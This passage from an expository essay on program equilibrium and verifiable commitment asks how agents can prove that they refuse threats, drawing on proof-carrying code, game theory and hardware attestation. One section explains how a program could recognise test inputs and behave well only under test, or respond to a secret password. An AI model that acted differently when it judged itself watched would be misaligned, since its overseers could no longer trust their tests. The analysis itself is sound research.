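Critch and colleagues describe two more programs. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With a large enough budget, it cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. It appears to defect only when its opponent would take advantage of it. According to Critch and colleagues, when DIMCID meets CooperateBot, both cooperate.

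Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" follows in one more step, because the first half is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists for any opponent. With a large budget, DIMCID therefore always defects, as DefectBot does.

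The 2026 paper also answers several of the questions that Critch and colleagues left open:

| Question | Critch and colleagues | Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against CupodBot | Conjecture: DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | Proved at every budget for their system |
| DupocBot against DIMCID | Open | Both defect if the budget is large |
| DIMCID against CooperateBot | Both cooperate | DIMCID defects if the budget is large |
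| CupodBot against CIMCIC | Open, with three possible results | Open, and tied to bounded consistency |
| A PrudentBot with a limited budget | Open | Exists, but its cooperation with itself is unresolved |

The mistake about DIMCID shows that judging an agent by reading its code can go wrong. The program is only a few lines long, yet the specialists who wrote it misjudged how it treats the simplest possible opponent.

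### Checking a proof from someone you don't trust

To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. Duclaux and colleagues didn't have to trust these agents, because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step.

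The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. The project team designed its own definitions and lists ten on which all the results depend. A reader who wants to rely on the results has to read those ten and trust Lean and an existing library of logic, but can skip nearly all of the 159,000 lines.

The computer scientist George Necula used the same division of labor in the 1990s to let computers run software from strangers. In proof-carrying code, the host computer publishes a safety rule, such as which parts of memory a program may read, and the program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The host works out from the code exactly what the proof has to establish, so the author can't substitute a proof of something else, and then checks the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered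 program still obeys the rule.

The author has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it. Critch and colleagues note that in realistic proof systems the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. A blind search for a proof of 1,000 characters might have to check 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts, while a host who receives the proof has to check only one.

In the threat game the target can take the author's role and the threatener the host's. Let *P* be the target's program and let *T*(*x*) mean that the message *x* is a threat. The target supplies *P* and a proof that

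for every *x*, if *T*(*x*), then *P*(*x*) = refuse.

Only the target needs to be a program, and the threatener can be a person with a proof checker. The argument doesn't need Löb's theorem either, because *P* doesn't have to predict the threatener.

If the system is sound and *P* is the program that will actually respond, the threatener can now put the probability of yielding at zero, which gives a threat an expected payoff of −5. With 20% refusers, evidence needed a likelihood ratio above eight to deter the threat. A valid proof has an unlimited ratio, because none exists for a program that yields to even one message in *T*. A refuser who burns money to prove itself has to burn more than a yielder would pay to avoid threats, whereas no amount of money would get a yielder a valid proof.

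The target can design its program so that the proof is short. The program might first test whether a message is a threat, refuse if it is, and otherwise pass the message on to the rest of its code. The proof then depends only on the test and the refusal, even if the rest is a neural network that nobody understands. But this proof covers one message at a time. After a refusal, the threatener might send an ordinary-looking invoice for the same amount, and the rest of the code might pay it. To rule this out, the target would need a proof that covers whole sequences of messages and shows that the rest of the code can't change or bypass the test.

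### Why there is no general test

Threateners cannot have a tool that correctly reports, for every program, whether it refuses every threat. This follows from the theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No procedure can determine, for every possible target, whether it refuses all threats. For any program *M*, we can build a target that responds to threats numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When it receives threat number *n*, it runs *M* for *n* steps, then yields if *M* has finished and refuses otherwise. The target always gives an answer, and it refuses every threat exactly when *M* runs forever. A tool that could always determine whether such a target refuses every threat could therefore determine whether any program runs forever,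 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Limiting the length of messages would avoid the theorem in principle, since one could run the target on every message. But with 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ messages of 100 characters, which is too many to test.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it's still possible to prove things about a particular program, and the target chooses which program to submit. It can avoid constructions like the one above and write its refusal so that the proof is easy. Some programs that refuse every threat will still have no proof that they do, and a threatener who insists on proof will treat them as if they might yield. Critch and colleagues observe a similar effect with DupocBot, which rewards opponents whose cooperation it can verify and gives nothing to those written in "spaghetti code", however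 cooperative they are.

### What counts as a threat?

The proof doesn't cover messages outside *T*, so somebody has to define *T* precisely. One possible definition, based on the threat game, is that a demand is a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than if the sender had done nothing, and the sender would also lose by following through. In the game, the target would lose 100 and the sender 5.

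This definition covers too much. Suppose a customer owes a shop $200 and the shop says it will sue, although a lawsuit would cost it more than $200. Suing would leave both worse off than if the shop did nothing, so the demand is a threat by this definition. A program that provably refuses all threats would therefore also refuse to pay any debt that would cost more to collect than it is worth. We could exclude demands for what the target owes, but then we would have to define who owes what. People can also disagree about what counts as the sender doing nothing. If a supplier stops deliveries that a factory depends on, the factory will call this harm, while the supplier will say that it is no longer helping.

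The definition also refers to facts that aren't in the message, such as how following through would affect the sender, and a program usually can't observe these. If the program relies on the sender's own figures, a threatener can claim that it would benefit from following through, and its demand no longer counts as a threat. Even though the target has proved what its policy is, its response then depends on the threatener's unverified claims.

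A definition based only on a message's wording avoids this, but it's easy to get around. The threatener has to see the definition to check the proof, so it also learns which messages the definition leaves out. If *T* covers messages that ask for money and announce harm, the threatener can do the harm first and then offer to sell the remedy. The definition would also cover the honest predictor's message to the homeowner about termites, even though the predictor wasn't going to cause any damage.

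A target can avoid defining threats by restricting what it does instead of what it responds to. Yale didn't have to decide which student complaints were threats, because its instructors couldn't change a recorded grade for any reason. Similarly, a program might provably make only payments whose recipients and amounts its owner fixed in advance. Such a proof is much easier to write and check, and rewording a demand doesn't get around the restriction. But the program also couldn't make any unexpected payment that its owner would have welcomed, just as a Yale instructor couldn't correct an honest mistake in a grade.

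## How accurate must the view of the agent be?

A proof about a program's code leaves no doubt about what the program will do. People who deal with an agent usually have weaker evidence, such as its manner, a few test runs, or code they only partly understand. This evidence is sometimes wrong, and an agent that depends on others judging it correctly is harmed by their mistakes.

### Gauthier's translucent cooperators

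The philosopher David Gauthier considered this problem for promises in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He compared two kinds of people in Prisoner's Dilemmas. Straightforward maximizers do whatever is best for them in the situation, so they defect. Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they take to be another constrained maximizer and defect against everyone else. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility.

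One condition is that others can see the disposition. If everyone could read it perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and never lose to a defector, but defectors would pass for cooperators and do better than them if nobody could read it. Gauthier thought real people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

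To find out how much better than guessing is enough, let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and loses out. Constrained maximizers make up a share *r* of the population. A player who exploits someone gets 1 and the victim gets 0, while mutual cooperation brings each player *c* and mutual defection brings each *n*. The average payoffs are

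constrained: *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

straightforward: *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*).

Both begin with *n*, the result when nobody cooperates. The constrained maximizer gains from successful cooperation and loses when a defector fools it, and the straightforward maximizer gains from fooling others. Constrained maximizers do better if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/[*r*(*c* − *n*)].

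Suppose that cooperation is worth 2/3, non-cooperation is worth 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximizers. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1 = 3, so recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the ratio is exactly 3 and both kinds of people get 0.4. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio must exceed 11, because they meet many defectors and few partners. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must exceed 2.

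In Gauthier's formula, two constrained maximizers who fail to recognize each other both defect. If each judges the other separately, one may cooperate while the other defects, but with these payoffs the threshold stays the same. Then *p* is the chance that one person correctly identifies a cooperator, and *q* is the chance that the same person mistakes a defector for one. So *p*/*q* is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and it has to exceed 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, it has to exceed 2 when half the population are constrained maximizers and 3.5 when a fifth are. The involuntary signs of emotion that Frank describes might sometimes be that reliable, but defectors who learn to copy them push the ratio closer to 1.

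### Bagwell's noisy commitment

Gauthier's condition suggests that a small amount of error does little harm. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, was much more pessimistic about commitments. He concluded that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. A leader and a follower each choose S or C, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

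| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets one point more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. But if the leader can visibly commit to S, the follower responds with S and the leader gets 5.

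Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is right only 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, they will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6. So if the follower is certain that the leader will keep the commitment, the leader has no reason to keep it. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, both play C and the follower ignores the report. The same argument works if the report is right 99.9999% of the time.

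Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. When the follower receives a report of C, that report is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is willing to choose either action. The follower plays S after about 49% of such reports, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, so the noise barely lowers the leader's payoff. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a theory of how players choose among equilibria that selects this one.

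This equilibrium requires a report that is right at least three-quarters of the time, the same threshold that Turocy's calculation gives. The leader loses 1 by playing S and gains 2 if the follower plays S, so the leader's choice must change the follower's probability of playing S by at least one half. If the follower always believes a report that is right with probability *v*, the leader's choice changes the follower's probability of playing S by 2*v* − 1, which reaches one half when *v* is three-quarters. At 99% accuracy, a third equilibrium also exists, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time.

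### Do people behave as Bagwell predicted?

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on 120 economics students in Berlin. They split the students into three equal groups, whose reports were never wrong, wrong 1% of the time, or wrong 10% of the time. Each group had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different followers.

With 1% noise, 13 leaders committed to S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Leaders were less consistent when reports were perfect, and 14 of them chose S in the last round, perhaps because the game had become so obvious that it bored them. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted, and that van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium described their behavior better.

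Models of long-run learning are less encouraging. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several ways players might adjust their strategies over time. Only one always led to the commitment outcome under noise, and it required players to know a lot about what everyone else was doing. The others could all end with both players choosing C, and this was the only long-run result in large populations where players experiment only occasionally. Five rounds in a lecture room may be too few to show such a drift.

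A cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as errors in observation can. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure that the leader has committed won't pay to check, and a leader who knows this has no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value if players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

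### Why refusals are different

These results may not apply to every agent that relies on others seeing its commitments. Bagwell's leader gives up a point every time it keeps its commitment instead of playing C, whereas the target in the threat game loses by refusing only when it is threatened.

Suppose the target first binds itself to a policy, and the threatener then receives a report, "refuser" or "yielder", that may be wrong. If the threatener is certain that the target refuses, it ignores a report of "yielder" and makes no threat. The target would gain nothing by secretly switching to yielding, because it already gets 0. So "no threat, refuse" remains an equilibrium however noisy the report is. It also remains one if checking the report lowers the threatener's payoff, since a threatener who expects refusal can decide not to threaten without checking.

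Bagwell's theorem also applies to this game, so the equilibria without random choices are the same under noise as when the players choose at the same time, and "no threat, refuse" is one of them. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved more generally that, for typical payoffs, small noise always leaves at least one noise-free outcome approximately intact. Their result requires payoffs without special ties. The threat game has such a tie because the target gets 0 when there is no threat, whatever its policy, so we have to check this game directly, as above.

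However, noise protects the bad equilibrium. If the threatener has a perfect view of the target, a target that expects threats can bind itself to refuse, and the threatener will see this and make no threat. If the view is only 99% accurate and the threatener is certain that the target will yield, it dismisses a report of "refuser" as an error and threatens anyway. A target that binds itself then loses 100 instead of the 10 it would lose by yielding.

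A threatener that is unsure whether its target is a refuser will take the report into account. If it thinks 20% of targets are refusers, a report of "refuser" deters it when the likelihood ratio is above eight, so the report must be right more than 8/9 of the time (about 89%). If it thinks only one target in a thousand is a refuser, the report must be right more than 99.95% of the time.

The target gains from becoming a refuser only if the report is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If threateners follow a report that is right 90% of the time, refusers receive threats 10% of the time and lose 10 on average, while yielders receive them 90% of the time and lose only 9.

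Some threateners may not look at the target's policy. If 5% of them threaten everyone, refusing is worthwhile only if the report that the others use is right more than 95% of the time. If 10% do, refusing is never worthwhile, even if the other 90% can see the target's policy perfectly.

Promises can work with a much less accurate view of the agent. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player cooperates after a report of "cooperator" and defects after a report of "defector". Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3, so the agent does better by cooperating if this raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than 1/3. A report that is right more than two-thirds of the time is accurate enough. But the other player has to keep acting on the reports, because the agent would do better by defecting against someone who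 cooperates regardless of them. Refusing threats requires a more accurate view while threateners are still unsure whether the agent will refuse, but once they all expect refusal, they no longer need to examine the agent.

### Evolution when others sometimes see what an agent wants

The target in these calculations chooses its policy, but a disposition may also spread because agents who have it do well. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied a population whose members may want things other than their own success. Each member does what it most prefers, but its actual payoffs in the game determine whether its preferences spread. For example, a person with a strong taste for revenge will take revenge even at a loss, and the taste spreads only if it brings enough benefits elsewhere. When two members meet, each sees the other's preferences with some fixed probability.

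If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma only mutual defection can be stable. Dekel and colleagues showed that, for outcomes in which players don't randomize, these conclusions mostly hold even when preferences are almost always or almost never visible.

The exception concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by switching alone. These are all stable if preferences are invisible, but an inefficient one may become unstable if there is any chance at all of seeing them. Aumann's game of bold and safe actions roughly shows how. Everyone plays safe and gets 7, though two bold players would each get 9. Newcomers who are bold only when they and their opponents have recognized each other as newcomers would get 9 in those rare meetings and 7 in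 all the others, so they would gradually take over.

*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the effect of these rare observations depends on how much they reveal. In Dekel and colleagues' model, the signal fully reveals the opponent's preferences when it arrives, so it can change which equilibria are stable even if it arrives only occasionally. Pardo showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often players receive it.

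Evolution of this kind doesn't clearly favor refusers. If agents are threateners as often as they are targets, a population where everyone makes threats and yields to them averages 0, because each threat only moves 10 from one agent to another. A population without threats also averages 0. Efficiency rules out threats that the threatener has to carry out, but it doesn't distinguish yielding from refusing.

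### Changing behavior without changing appearance

So far the errors have been accidental. An agent may also look for changes that others can't see, such as replacing a program that keeps its promises with one that looks the same but breaks them. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens if an agent can always make such a change.

In one model, a program receives a belief about its opponent's program instead of the program itself. The belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If every program produces a belief that is certain and correct, the game is an ordinary program game. If all programs produce the same belief, the beliefs carry no information about the actual programs, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

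A player has undetectable deviations if it can always make its program act differently without affecting the opponent's belief. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there is another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and produces the same belief in the opponent as the first program.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without random choices are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game without random choices. The proof is short:

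1. Suppose that two programs form an equilibrium in which player 1's action is not the best response to player 2's.
2. Player 1 has another program that takes the best response and that player 2's program can't tell apart from player 1's original one.
3. If player 1 submits it, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and takes the same action.
4. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

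The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, players can reach any such Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that ignore their input and always take the equilibrium action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. A program can reward cooperation only if cooperation changes what the program observes. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that an additional signal can improve an employment contract only if it adds information about what the worker did.

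The condition is demanding because, for every program and every action, there must be a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. With eight programs and two actions, for example, it can hold only if the opponent sorts the programs into at most four groups. But a particular promise can fail under a much weaker condition. If a program that keeps the promise looks the same to the opponent as one that breaks it, the player can submit the one that breaks it, whatever is true of the other programs.

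"No threat, refuse" and "threaten, yield" are both Nash equilibria of the base threat game, so both remain possible. A target that could secretly switch from refusing to yielding may still be safe, but if so, it is because the threatener already expects it to refuse. Showing the threatener its program does not help create that expectation.

### Why testing leaves a gap

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate undetectable deviations with a black-box test, in which an observer runs a program on chosen inputs and records its responses without examining the code. The program's owner can change its behavior on any input outside the test without being noticed.

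Choosing the tests secretly and at random helps. A target that gives in to one demand in a hundred, and can't tell tests from real threats, passes 207 random tests less than one time in eight. A target that never gives in is therefore more than eight times as likely to pass them all. But a target that gives in only to demands containing a certain password would pass almost any number of random tests.

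The threatener can test the exact demand it intends to make, but the program may receive other information along with the demand. It might check whether the payment account contains real money, or whether the threatener has obtained the secret it threatens to publish. A program could refuse whenever these checks indicate a test and yield otherwise. It would pass every test it could recognize, so passing would be no evidence about how it responds to a real threat. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter such behavior only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from those in the actual interaction.

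### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues also ran an experiment with partial views. They used eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four were DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four run their opponent's program against simple test programs before choosing. One of these, TitForTatBot, does whatever its opponent would do against a program that always cooperates.

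The experiment varied two quantities on scales from 0 to 1. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Caution is how probable it must be that the opponent is one the program would cooperate with before the program cooperates. A program with a caution of 0.8 works out how it would treat each possible opponent, and cooperates if it believes there is at least an 80% chance that it faces one it would cooperate with. Even DupocBot is exploitable under this rule, since it may have proved that the likely opponents would cooperate and then meet an unlikely one that defects.

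There were two kinds of signals. Behavioral signals make programs look alike if they take the same actions against most of the eight, and syntactic signals make them look alike if their code has a similar structure. For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs became more common when they earned more than average. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

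| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. A signal at that level leaves a program about as uncertain as if it faced one of three equally likely opponents. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges of the behavioral signals they cycled, with both players cooperating about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, but no population above the thresholds ended there.

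These thresholds exist because a change in belief has no effect unless it moves the belief across the level of caution. Deviations are still detectable, since even a weak signal produces a slightly different belief for each of the eight programs. A caution of 1 requires certainty, and these signals leave some probability on every program unless transparency is complete.

The exact numbers depend on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues also tried lists of seven, ten and twelve programs, but only with full transparency. Under that condition, every simulated population reached full cooperation with seven, eight or twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The list of ten added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, even unconditional defectors. The thresholds for partial views might be quite different with those lists. No one in the experiment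 could write a new program that looked like DupocBot but defected, which is what a player trying to exploit others would do.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that, in two of the pairings, DupocBot doesn't find the proof it needs. Whether it finds that proof, and so how it acts, depends on the unsolved problem about the lengths of consistency proofs. If it does find the proof, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, full cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, with ranges in between where it is impossible.

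### Knowing only how similar two programs are

In 2023, Oesterheld and several co-authors studied programs that get even less information about their opponents. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives one number measuring how similar it is to its opponent and outputs a probability of cooperating.

A similarity score could be enough to support a promise to cooperate. Suppose two players submit programs that cooperate when their similarity is high. If one player switches to a program that defects, the score falls and the other program becomes less likely to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, switching leaves that player worse off if it reduces this likelihood by more than a third, so the score can contain a fair amount of error.

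But the score has to reflect changes in what a program does, and changing one word in a long program can turn cooperation into defection. On the syntactic scale that Duclaux and colleagues use, which runs from 0 to 1, changing one element out of 1,000 moves a program by only 0.001. A score based on behavior would reflect the change more reliably, but computing it requires knowing how both programs behave in the encounter itself.

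The score is even less useful to a threatener, because it can't predict whether a target will yield from how closely the target's program resembles the threatener's. The threatener could compare the target with a known refuser instead, but a yielder could copy the refuser's program and change only the line that handles real threats.

### A policy that may not bind

An agent may also show others its policy accurately and then not follow it every time. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a sender who recommends actions to a receiver under a policy that binds only with some probability. When the policy doesn't bind, the sender recommends whatever it likes, and the receiver never learns whether the policy was binding.

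Before the sender and receiver interact, a trusted certifier gives the receiver a sample of recommendations and the facts the sender knew when making them. The sender can't influence the sample. With enough data, the receiver learns how recommendations relate to the facts overall, but it can't always separate the binding policy from the sender's free choices. Zhang and Li show that the receiver often doesn't need to separate them, because its best response depends only on the overall pattern.

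Their model concerns persuasion, but we can apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a certified sample shows that a target refuses 80% of demands. Its policy of refusal might bind 80% of the time, with the target yielding whenever it is free to choose. Or the policy might bind 60% of the time, with the target choosing to refuse half of the remaining demands. In both cases, the expected payoff of a threat is 15 × 0.2 − 5 = −2, so the threatener makes no threat, even without knowing which is true.

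The difference matters if something later changes the target's free choices. Suppose the target becomes frightened and yields whenever its policy doesn't bind. In the first case, it still refuses 80% of the time, and the expected payoff of a threat stays negative. In the second case, it refuses only 60% of the time, and the expected payoff rises to 15 × 0.4 − 5 = 1. A threatener who had seen only the certified sample could not tell which target it faced.

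## How can others know that the disclosed code is what will act?

A target can publish a program, attach a valid proof that it refuses every threat, and still pay the next blackmailer. The owner may never have installed the program, or may answer demands in person. Before relying on the proof, a threatener needs to know five things:

1. The code has the stated property.
2. It is the code that the target has installed.
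3. It runs unaltered.
4. It controls the action, so the target has no other way to yield.
5. It will still control the action when the threat comes.

Suppose each link is 95% likely to hold, the links fail independently, and a target with any broken link yields. All five links then hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that the target yields. A threat has an expected payoff of about −1.6, so the threatener doesn't make one. At 90% per link, all five hold only 59% of the time, and the expected payoff rises to about 1.1, so the evidence no longer deters the threat. The break-even point is about 92% per link.

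The first result holds even if the links don't fail independently. If no two links ever failed together, five failure rates of 5% would add up to 25%, which is still below one-third. The assumption that a broken link means yielding matters more. If a fifth of the targets with a broken link refused anyway, 90% reliability per link would be just enough. But owners often break a link because they want to be able to yield, so a threatener has little reason to assume that many would refuse.

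### Proving a property of secret code

For the first link, the target can supply a proof about its code, as described earlier, but the threatener normally has to read the code to check the proof. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the behavior of whole systems. The owner first publishes a sealed fingerprint of the secret system. (Cryptographers call this a commitment, in a different sense from the one used here.) The fingerprint reveals nothing about the system, but the owner can't later claim that it came from a different one. The owner also publishes a certificate, which assigns a whole number to each state the system can be in. The number never rises, and it falls at every step of a certain kind,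 so only finitely many such steps can occur. Violating the specification would take infinitely many of them. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the number behaves this way in the secret system.

The method requires trust in the cryptography but not in the owner. Its main limit is the size of the system it can handle. Within two hours, the general version handled systems with up to about 4,000 states, and a version for systems written as simple linear rules handled about two million. A program with only 21 bits of memory can have two million states. The specification also stays public, so a threatener can still look for gaps in the target's definition of a threat.

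### From published code to installed code

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and finding two files with the same string is practically impossible. If the target publishes the hash of its program, anyone who later receives a file can check, without trusting the target, whether it is the same program. But the hash doesn't show that any machine runs the file.

People also read source code, while machines run the machine code that a compiler translates it into. Two translations of the same source can differ because compilers often record dates or folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anybody who compiles the source gets the same file with the same hash. The threatener can then connect a proof about the source to a hash of the machine code, but has to trust that the compiler translated the source correctly. A proof about the machine code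 itself removes the need for that trust.

To find out what a distant machine is running, the threatener needs attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for a similar problem. A developer claims that an AI agent's replies pass through a safety filter, but users can't see whether they do. The developer puts the filter in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The system then works as follows:

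1. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The program produces a reply and computes a hash of the reply together with the user's message.
3. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the chip maker or cloud provider vouches for.
4. The user checks the signature, recomputes the first hash from the published code, and compares the second with the message and reply.

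In trials, these checks caught all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the reply. The protected version was 34% slower on average. It also needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because everything had to stay in memory. The slowdown and extra expense are small for a target that expects to lose a lot to threats.

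The developer's own agent runs behind the filter and stays secret. A target could similarly put a public refusal rule in front of a private program. To stop the private program from tampering with the rule, Jin and colleagues suggest limiting that program to text instructions that the machine can't execute as code. Attestation doesn't make the filter accurate, and one of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. If a target's filter missed 46% of threats and the target paid each time, then even with genuine attestation a threat would still have an expected payoff of 15 × 0.46 − 5 = 1.9.

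### How far can one trust the hardware?

Basic attestation covers the moment a program starts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as evidence that a machine launched the approved software, and notes that its strength depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved programs and trust in the vendor. The program may behave differently after it starts, for example because an attacker exploits a bug. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an AI agent's actions by checking whether they stay within its authorized job. That helps someone supervising an agent, but a threatener wants to know about an action the target hasn't taken yet.

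A more serious problem is that the target may own the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require physical access to the computer. Both use a device placed between the memory modules and their slots (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). On some Intel systems, an attacker can extract the signing key and forge attestation reports. A yielder that owns such a machine could forge a report that it runs a refuser. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

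Sakurai's alternative is to prove who looks after the machine. A trusted organization, such as a cloud provider, signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the verifier checks that the attestation report comes from one of those processors. This adds about five milliseconds. The threatener then has to trust both the chip maker and the organization, which must keep attackers away from its machines. The design doesn't protect against an organization that fails to do this, so a large company can't remove doubts about itself by certifying its own computers.

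Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also attest to each other. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called CrossGuard that lets programs on Intel and AMD hardware do this without a shared trust infrastructure. An ordinary digital signature would not be enough, because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Credentials establish the agent's identity, not the condition of its software.

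### Proving each run

Cryptographic proofs can also replace trust in the hardware. In the general form given in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), such a proof establishes that the prover ran a particular program on a particular input and obtained a particular output. Like the proofs described earlier, it depends on a sound proof system.

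*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs could then handle networks about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every step of a reply from a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. For 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply, and costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. It doesn't hide the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely.

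FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic and several partners released in November 2026, does hide them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens a second on one processor. This took about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the system covers at most 1,024 tokens at a time and does not cover random choices of words.

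Neither system shows that the program controls anything. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on a related design, states that its proofs show that a provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did what. A target could send the threatener a valid proof that its program answered "refuse" and then pay by phone.

Song's design also tolerates some deviation, because it is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants the advertised model, but a target can turn a refusal into an agreement by changing one word. Song also requires the provider to fix any hidden instructions in advance, because the same network can give opposite answers under different instructions. A threatener who knew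 only the weights would not know whether the network had instructions to pay.

### Does the program control the money?

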